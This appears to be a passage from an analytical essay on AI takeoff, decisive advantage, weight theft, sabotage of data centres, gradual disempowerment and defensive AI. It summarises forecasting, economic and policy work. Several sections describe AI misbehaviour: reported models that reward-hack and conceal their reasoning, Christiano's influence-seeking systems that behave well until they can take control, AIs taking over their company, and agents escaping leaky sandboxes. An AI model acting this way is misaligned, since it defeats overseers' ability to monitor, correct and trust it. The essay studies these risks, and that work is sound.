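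Theft could erase even the larger gap. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the rival steals the leader's newest weights, the two sides' models are equally good that day, whether the gap was 1.4 to 1 or 64 to 1. The rival may still be weaker, since with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only a tenth as many copies. But if the stolen model can do AI research, the rival can start its own doublings from the leader's level. If the rival couldn't improve the model, it would be 64 to 1 behind again six months later unless it stole a newer one.

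### Kokotajlo's case for a slow but decisive takeoff

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a soft takeoff would leave a single project or AI able to dominate the world.

Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 Elo points above the entire world of 1910. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90 per cent of the time. If technology moves ten to a hundred times faster, as in a soft takeoff, thirty years of progress takes between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

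Kokotajlo then explained how a project could keep such a lead when the rest of the world makes most of the discoveries. In his model, every project can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, since spies would still have to work their way into organisations run by people. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He also thought rich backers could support a secretive project for years, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind through heavy losses.

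In the comments, Christiano repeated that selling a technology usually pays better than hoarding it, and added that the seller can spend the proceeds on more research and computing power. A company that hoarded everything in a booming economy would quickly fall behind, because backers who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later. Another commenter suggested that a company could avoid this problem by selling the use of its AI without revealing how the AI works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now make much of their money this way, so Christiano's objection applies mainly to a company that sells nothing.

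Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and then easily win a war. Kokotajlo pointed out that a government can tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project, which removes the financial pressure.

Other commenters doubted that a technological lead would convert so easily into conquest. One argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910 because the older economy could not provide the supplies it needed. The same commenter noted that the United States had roughly a thirty-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Another pointed out that Kokotajlo's thirty-year figure came from countries that were already a sizeable part of the world, whereas an AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, or about seventeen doublings away from matching it. Kokotajlo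 answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller fraction of the region's resources and ruled it three years later. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, so his success is better evidence that a small group can take control of large forces than that it can defeat them.

Kokotajlo later abandoned the argument because it treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time, a flaw none of the commenters had noticed. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, it is like a car getting 90 per cent of its acceleration from a strong wind that pushes the second car just as hard. The distance still grows slightly,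 but the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He imagined it gaining control of its government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", most likely after its own AIs had taken over the company. This would take far less power than defeating a government in a war. The 30 per cent is his guess, but he is right to focus on the leader's share of research, because a leader's prospects depend less on the speed of AI progress than on how much of that progress it can keep to itself.

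### A model of economic dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when a lead would grow on its own. The model has a leading bloc and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower catches up by imitating the leader.

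When hardware is plentiful, the core of the model is two equations. Let T be the gap in technology and D the gap in deployment, both measured as logarithms. Once the leader's initial head start has faded,

change in T per year = −pT + bD

change in D per year = cT − qD

where p and q are the rates at which the follower catches up, b is how much wider use improves the technology, and c is how much better technology widens use. If p and q are positive, the lead dies away when p × q is larger than b × c, and grows without limit when it is smaller. With p and q at 0.2, and b and c at 0.1, the comparison is 0.04 against 0.01, and the follower catches up. If b and c are 0.9, it's 0.04 against 0.81, and even a tiny lead eventually becomes enormous.

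An intelligence explosion corresponds to a negative p, which means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. The technology gap then widens even if nobody uses the AI for anything else.

A hardware shortage at first limits how much AI the leader can deploy. But the leader is richer, and if it spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, the shortage comes to limit mainly the follower. Sytsma calls this a "hardware moat".

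Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, investment that responded either quickly or slowly, and other values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. At that point, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income each year. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In the rest, the gap was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

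Longer head starts made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 62 per cent of runs with a two-year one. Head starts made almost no difference to whether the follower caught up, because in the equations the size of the lead affects how far apart the blocs end up but not whether the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges that followers might catch up faster when the gap is larger, since they would have more to copy. In that case, the gap could level off at some very large size.

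The figure of one half depends on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs, so it is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technology lead reinforces itself from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. A positive value means an intelligence explosion, so more than 60 per cent of the runs assumed one from the start. Unsurprisingly, 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps occurred in those runs. Sytsma set the upper end of the range by combining Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software with Sytsma's own assumptions that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The values for b and c range from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence from which to estimate them.

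The other 82 hundredfold gaps are more informative because they opened even though the follower was steadily copying the leader's technology. The hardware moat caused 80 of them. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the gap took a median of about 14.5 years to reach a hundredfold in these runs, compared with about ten years in runs with an intelligence explosion. The fastest of the intelligence explosion runs took three years.

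Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. It prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented the gap in just 19 per cent and 1 per cent of those runs, respectively. Starting a response earlier generally helped more than making it more forceful.

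The model leaves out war, alliances and trade in goods between the blocs. It assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and does what its operators want. It is about income, and Sytsma takes no position on whether a much richer bloc could dominate a poorer one by force. A poor country with nuclear weapons might still be very hard to coerce.

### How far behind the followers are

In Sytsma's model, the rate at which followers copy the leader is an assumption. For AI models, researchers can partly measure this rate using open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They compare an open-weight model's release date with that of the first closed model to reach the same score. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer.

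In mid-2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer tests, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours, it only matched a model almost seven months older. The longer tests are weaker evidence because AISI has fewer of them.

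Other estimates vary widely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the lag of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days on 3 December 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation show that Chinese models have improved at hacking since early 2025 but have consistently trailed American ones.

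These estimates of the lag range from three to ten months. If capability doubles every six months, the leader would be 1.4 to 3.2 times as capable as the follower, a disadvantage that a determined rival could overcome with more chips. If it doubles every month, the leader would be 8 to about 1,000 times as capable, so today's lag is reassuring only if it shrinks as progress speeds up.

The lead could also grow, because some of the copying depends on what the leaders allow. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation, while the American government has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. As a result, the lag of Chinese models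 might widen from between three and six months to about nine. Stealing a model's weights, by contrast, requires neither the leader's cooperation nor a long training run, though the thief would still need chips to run the model at scale.

A leading company's closest rivals are other companies with closed models, and open-weight developers are much further behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's short tasks, were about equally good. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, both in the same month. Neither company could dominate the other with a lead of a few weeks, unless doublings also took only weeks.

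### Models that stay inside the company

All of these comparisons use models that companies have released or let outsiders test. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic described a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though smaller than the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

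By November the difference was apparently much larger. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. One was a version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician had used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics for more than a century. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees were also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only.

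Nobody has published how many months long this gap is, but it adds to the followers' lag. If the internal models are three months ahead of the public ones, an open-weight developer that appears to be four to seven months behind is actually seven to ten months behind. Rivals also can't distil an unreleased model, because they can't use it. When a company uses such a model for AI research, only that company benefits, so less of the acceleration comes from the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison. This matches the version of the worked example in which the gap grows to 64 to 1.

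Keeping models private is therefore the best current evidence for a decisive lead, but Anthropic and OpenAI both have such models, so neither has the advantage to itself. By the same account, neither company has found a reliable way to control them, which also weakens the evidence. The reported problems include models that cheat to earn rewards in training and that conceal their real reasoning. An AI that its developer cannot control may give the developer no advantage, however capable it is, and might hold the advantage itself.

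### Coalitions, theft and sabotage

Rivals that can't match the leader individually might match it together. If capability adds up, two rivals that are each behind by 1.4 to 1 are jointly ahead of the leader by the same margin. At 64 to 1, it would take 64 rivals to match the leader, so a coalition has to form early. It would also have to share its best models among its members, which would give spies more places to steal them from.

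Christiano doubted that anybody would need to organise such a coalition. Companies that trade technology already benefit from one another's discoveries, so he expected the coalition to look much like the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy or steal ideas from so large a group far more easily than the group could steal them from one secretive company. Shutting the leader out would require something close to a worldwide embargo. He also pointed out that the second to tenth most powerful states could always have combined to defeat the strongest but have rarely done so. He expected two or three blocs of nearly equal strength, which would still prevent dominance as long as they stayed nearly equal.

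A weaker state could also sabotage the leader's AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states would do this to any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and go as far as bombing its data centres. Since every state would know this, none could safely try to dominate the others. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

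A state doesn't need equal ability in AI to sabotage the leader. A state that is 64 to 1 behind can still have missiles, and a large data centre is hard to hide and impossible to move quickly. Sabotage also works well with weight theft, because a state that has already copied the leader's model can damage the leader's data centres and end up in the better position.

The threat works only if the state notices the danger in time. If capability doubles every month and a government needs three months to detect a breakthrough, agree on what it means and act, the leader's AI will be eight times as capable by the time it acts. Unreleased models make detection harder, since the rival can't test them. From outside, a data centre running an intelligence explosion may look much like one training an ordinary commercial model.

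This uncertainty could also lead a government to attack when it has no reason to. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay observed that an AI could cause a nuclear war without being able to win one, if leaders believed it gave them enough of an advantage. A rival could also overestimate that advantage and bomb the data centres of a country that was nowhere near dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reduce this risk by making clear in advance what would provoke an attack and by letting one another see more of their AI projects. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also require AI companies and their governments to reveal some of what they now keep secret.

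## Losing control without a decisive moment

Rivalry may stop any one company or country from dominating the rest, but people could still lose control through many small changes, each of which somebody had a good reason to make.

With her accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh tries to describe an existential catastrophe, a disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, that happens without a decisive moment. The usual idea of such a catastrophe mostly excludes this possibility. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

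### Small harms and a modest shock

Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance spreads between connected parts. The disturbance starts in one part, grows through feedback as it spreads and, past some threshold, changes the state of the whole system.

A power grid is a simple example. Suppose ten lines share a load equally and each can carry 100 units. If each carries 80 and one fails, the other nine take on its load and carry about 89 each. If each carries 92 and one fails, the other nine would have to carry about 102 each, so they fail too. The lights stay on while the load on each line gradually rises from 80 to 92, but by the end a single fault is enough to cause a blackout.

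Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", takes its name from the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fabricated news has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

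An attack on three continents' grids is not a modest shock, and it would badly hurt a healthy society too, so the scenario illustrates the hypothesis imperfectly. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but the world economy recovered from it. The scenario needs a further reason why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

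### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. Cultures have depended on people to carry them on, so customs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out.

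If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these institutions can neglect people and still thrive. The changes reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying, a government that depends on that company has reason to listen, and people may come to see the arrangement as progress as AI makes more of their culture. All of this could happen without any AI seeking power, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

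People might also lose the ability to object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which officials delegate decisions because human deliberation looks slow, lose the skills they no longer practise, and eventually can't contest what the AI decides, even though citizens keep their votes throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly counts a loss as existential only if people have lost their influence and have also permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back, and plenty of automation would meet neither condition.

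### Following the tax money

The argument is easiest to trace in the tax system, because governments publish the figures. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) put the European Union's average tax rate at 37.0 per cent on income from labour and 19.6 per cent on income from capital, such as profits and rents. Labour receives about 51.9 per cent of all income. The table shows what would happen if that share fell and the tax rates stayed the same.

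| Labour's share of income | Tax from labour, per €100 of income | Tax from capital, per €100 of income | Total | Part that comes from labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.9% (2023) | €19.2 | €9.4 | €28.6 | 67% |
| 30% | €11.1 | €13.7 | €24.8 | 45% |
| 10% | €3.7 | €17.6 | €21.3 | 17% |

If the economy had doubled by the time labour's share reached 10 per cent, the government would collect about 50 per cent more than it does now, but it would depend much less on workers.

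Bastani and colleagues model a far smaller change, in which machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. The economy grows by 12 per cent, but the budget deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of GDP, almost entirely because income moves to lightly taxed capital. If the government holds public services at their old level instead of expanding them with demand, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 per cent of GDP, unless foreigners own much of the new capital and take their income home.

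ITIF (2026), an American technology-policy think tank, doubts that AI will destroy the tax base. Labour's share of American income has fallen by an average of only 0.1 per cent a year over 73 years. ITIF calculates that it would have to drop from 57 to about 52 per cent in one year to reduce tax revenue, and that economic growth would make up the loss by the following year. This is a good answer to anyone who expects governments to run out of money, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about whom a government depends on, which can change even while total revenue rises. The historical rate is also a poor guide to the effects of AI that can replace workers in most jobs, since earlier machines always left plenty of work that only people could do.

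A government could look for revenue elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest that consumption taxes may become the main source once AI displaces labour, though they warn that AI may erode human consumption as a tax base too. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), ordinary corporation tax would bring Britain almost nothing from AI companies, because most of the profit would leave the country as a licence fee that businesses can deduct. A tax on robots would also miss this profit, which Britain could reach only with a levy on AI revenue or a tax on the money as it left the country. The treasury would then have to care a great deal about a few firms, some of them foreign.

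The last link in the chain is political. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, compares a state funded by such a tax to one funded by oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia or Oman. It says most citizens of these oil states are poor because their governments don't need their labour. The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries, but both are monarchies whose citizens have little say over how the state spends its money. Norway, by contrast, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments lose their reasons to look after people, but it doesn't show that a democracy would decay once its revenue came from AI.

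Even a generous government might leave its citizens in a weak position. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that people who relied on the state for all their income could get ahead only by campaigning for larger payments to their own group. They might also have to compete with AI for the resources that support them, since those resources could instead support millions of simulated beings who seemed more deserving.

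### Christiano's two failure stories

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had already described a slow loss of control. Christiano thought failure would probably not come from a malicious AI that surprised its creators and quickly overpowered everybody, and he offered two alternative stories.

In the scenario Paul Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. A police force can learn by trial and error how to reduce reported crimes, for example by discouraging people from reporting them, but learning how to prevent crime is harder. Companies likewise pursue profit, and politicians try to look helpful. People correct each measure when they see it going wrong. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for them, so they hand that job to AI as well, which again pursues something measurable. For a while people really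 do get richer, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

There is some evidence that people can approve of AI behaviour that isn't good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or make personal decisions for them. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the risk was moderate or severe. Training models on those ratings alone would make the problem worse. The ratings data also contained more such conversations by late 2025 than a year earlier, though the kind of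 user who leaves ratings may have changed. The study covers single conversations and can't show whether anyone lost influence over society.

Christiano's other story, "going out with a bang", depends on AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that score well in training, and an influence-seeking system has good reason to score well because doing so gets it deployed. Such systems are helpful and seem harmless as long as this helps them gain influence. Developers fix the small failures, so there may never be a medium-sized one to warn people. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to behave well.

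In both this story and Kasirzadeh's, a long weakening is followed by a shock, but this one also explains why people couldn't rebuild afterwards. They would be sharing the world with capable AI systems that they couldn't get rid of. Christiano also describes a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders one day issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

In both of Christiano's stories, developers have failed to make AI try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers succeed. AI also spreads widely through society in both stories before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. Christiano wrote that in a fast takeoff much the same thing would happen inside an AI laboratory instead, so the society-wide versions are less likely if his recent forecasts of rapid progress are right.

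### Whether people could correct the course

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages may disappear but points out that people will still own the machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, anyone can make more of them by adding computing power, so competition would push their pay towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Because ownership is very unequal, he expects wealth and power to become concentrated. But he can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control too, since they could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, everyone being disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

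For most people the difference may not matter much. Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher, told Shapira in 2026 that he put the chance of doom at only 5 to 10 per cent. His main scenario is gradual disempowerment, and he worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies enfeebling the public.

Defenders of the paper answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits has nothing to fall back on. They also doubt that formal authority continues to carry real power. British tax collectors work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in what they collect. The example also weakens their case, because English kings lost their power over taxation through a civil war, an execution and a revolution rather than through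 a quiet drift.

Davidson's other main argument is that people can study a slow harm as it develops and use AI to help them fix it, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may leave no chance to respond. The defenders reply that people would have to fix a slow harm through the same governments, courts and media that are getting weaker.

A small model helps to show when each side would be right. Let S be the strength of a society's institutions, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully working), and let d be the damage that AI does to them each year. Repair requires both something to fix and working institutions to fix it, so

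change in S per year = r × S × (1 − S) − d

where r measures how good people are at repair. If r is 0.4, the most that repair can ever add is 0.1 a year, which happens when S is 0.5. With d at 0.09, institutions settle at a strength of about 0.66 and stay there. If d then rises to 0.11, repair can't keep up, and they decline to nothing over about 32 years.

Suppose people bring the damage back down to 0.09. If they do it in year 21, when S is about 0.4, the institutions recover, but by year 27, when S is about 0.3, repair is too weak and the decline continues. The last chance for this reduction to work passes just before year 25, and no event that year marks it.

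These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured r or d. Davidson in effect expects AI to raise r. If honest AI advice doubled it to 0.8, institutions would withstand damage of 0.11 and settle at about 0.84. Kulveit and colleagues expect r to fall as officials lose their skills and citizens lose their leverage. Christiano described where that would lead in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they will eventually be unable to take it back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world will be an AI that doesn't want them to.

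Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People have often fought disruptive technology, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who went on strike partly over AI in 2023. The European Union may also protect its workers better than the United States does. Jedlička expects serious conflict, possibly before the most powerful AI arrives, because people will act on what they think is coming.

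His examples suggest that timing is crucial. The Luddites had little lasting effect, whereas the screenwriters won protections because the studios still needed scripts, and a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers. Resistance is a good reason to doubt that people will drift passively into powerlessness, but it is most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still small and fewer people feel it.

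### Harm without an attacker

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many agents' actions, with no single culprit or defining event. Even if defensive AI can stop a deliberate attack, it would have nothing to defeat in the tax example. Companies bought cheaper labour, the treasury taxed whoever had the money, and officials took advice that was usually right. A security system monitoring all this would detect no intruder and no broken law. To stop the loss of control, it would have to overrule people's lawful choices, which would itself take control away from them.

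Some slow scenarios do contain an enemy. A defensive AI could block the attack on the power grids in Kasirzadeh's scenario, which would be worthwhile, but the society would be just as fragile when the next shock came. In Christiano's second story, the influence-seeking systems behave well until the moment of failure, so a defender has little evidence to act on beforehand. He adds that people would need AI to detect influence-seeking systems smarter than they are, and that the detector could also be an influence-seeker.

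Defensive AI could speed up the loss of control. In 1917 the Tsar fell after soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on crowds. A government with automated police and troops wouldn't face that risk. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain any revolution.

The measures that might help are closer to administration than to combat. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Kasirzadeh would keep central control over the development of the most advanced AI to guard against a sudden catastrophe, and would add a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system in a similar way. These bodies would need to recognise a threshold before society crossed it, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which warning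 signs to look for.

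## How a well-intentioned AI could win

Defensive AI is more useful when there is an attacker to stop. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known case for it in January 2024. He told TIME that if somebody built a dangerous AI, by mistake or on purpose, smarter and better-behaved AIs would take it down, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people.

LeCun expects dangerous AIs to be rare because he thinks the desire to dominate is a product of evolution and unrelated to intelligence. Humans have it because they evolved in groups with hierarchies, whereas orangutans, which live mostly alone, don't. He thinks developers would have no reason to build this desire into their products, since nobody would buy them. He also expects the "good guys" to stay ahead. He would rather society publish powerful AI as widely as possible, so that progress is too fast for criminals to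 keep up, than keep it secret and hope they never get hold of it.

But a criminal can download a published model on the same day as a hospital, so publishing removes the delay that was supposed to hold the criminal back. In Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025), LeCun accepts that shutting rival countries out of open research would delay them, but says they would get the technology anyway and the country shutting them out would lose the benefit of their discoveries. That may be a good reason for a country to keep its research open, but open research speeds up good and bad actors alike, so it doesn't put the good ones ahead. If both have the same model, the good side has to win by having more of everything else, such as chips, skilled staff and people looking for weaknesses.

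### Police without a monopoly on force

TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that although the police have a legal monopoly, Americans can buy a gun almost anywhere and many have access to extremely powerful weapons. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. He added that there are countless ways to build a bad AI, but the important question is whether there is a way to get it right.

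The comparison with guns supports a narrower claim than LeCun's. American police don't need to own every gun, because they can bring more officers and heavier weapons to almost any fight. They often arrive after the shooting, but a country can survive that because no gunman can kill everyone in it. If one AI could do damage on that scale, stronger defensive AI would help only if it stopped the attack in time. LeCun is right that a long list of possible disasters proves little, but a way to get AI right helps only if developers use it, and TIME had asked about developers who don't.

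LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds AI to learn from video and other sensor data instead of mainly from text. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he calls better language models a slow way to human-level AI and rules out a data centre full of geniuses within a year. He has not become more worried, either. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) covers an October interview in which he completely dismissed the risk of extinction. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run AI they don't yet trust. He may well be right about the cause, but it's not reassuring that well-funded, well-intentioned defenders built leaky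 sandboxes, because sandboxes are themselves a defence against hostile AI.

In Seoul later that month, LeCun said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and take control. As 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he also said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. He had made no such exception in 2024. It is a big exception because an AI that is good at software can help build the next AI and can break into other people's computers. Both could happen while robots still struggle with physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

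LeCun's dispute with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is about who should have access to powerful models. On 22 November, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of open models to stay in control, and compared him to the Ottoman rulers who restricted Arabic printing. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) notes that historians question parts of that story. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. Amodei is concerned that a company can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas it can monitor a closed model and cut off a user who abuses it. LeCun's good AIs would have to deal with every misuse of those weights for as long as anybody kept a copy.

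### Many AIs that check one another

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, makes a more careful case for relying on many AIs. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI* that concentrated power is the greatest risk AI poses, a view partly shaped by his family's memories of dictatorship in Egypt. He thinks competition among several companies with closed models already makes a monopoly much less likely, and that open-weight models reduce the risk further. He wants developers to use one another's AIs to check their own. Closed models can also be used for this, so his case depends less than LeCun's on giving everybody the weights.

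Naam's main practical argument is that defenders are scattered. Each hospital, water company and small website runs its own software, and a few protected institutions with the best AI couldn't secure all of it for them. He expects software defenders to have the advantage eventually, but he expects break-ins to get worse first because attackers adopt new tools faster. He points out that many current attackers use closed commercial models whose safety rules they have bypassed, so keeping model weights secret doesn't keep AI away from criminals.

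Like LeCun, Naam compares AI to the printing press. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI wrote that the Church must keep full control of printing because it could spread serious evils as well as useful books. Within a generation, Martin Luther's followers had used the press to break the Church's monopoly. Naam says the Pope was right to fear for his institution, but the example is less comforting than Naam makes it sound, because more than a century of religious wars followed the Reformation. Few people now would give up printing to undo those wars, partly because Europe recovered.

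Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction. Eighteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had reached the opposite conclusion because he thought AI would probably meet much the same condition.

### The first-mover defence

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate for them to work. A "majoritarian" strategy needs most developers to build safe AI and can tolerate a few who don't. A "unanimous" strategy needs all of them, and a "local" strategy needs only one project to succeed. People can't choose freely among these, because the technology determines how much damage one AI can do.

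If a single hostile AI can't cause a global catastrophe, a friendly majority of AIs is enough to protect humanity. LeCun and Naam describe this scenario. Suppose instead that the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence could destroy humanity if it were hostile, and could prevent any hostile successor if it were friendly. The outcome would then depend on that first AI. Its builders would have to make it friendly only once, but on the first try and before anyone less careful reaches the threshold.

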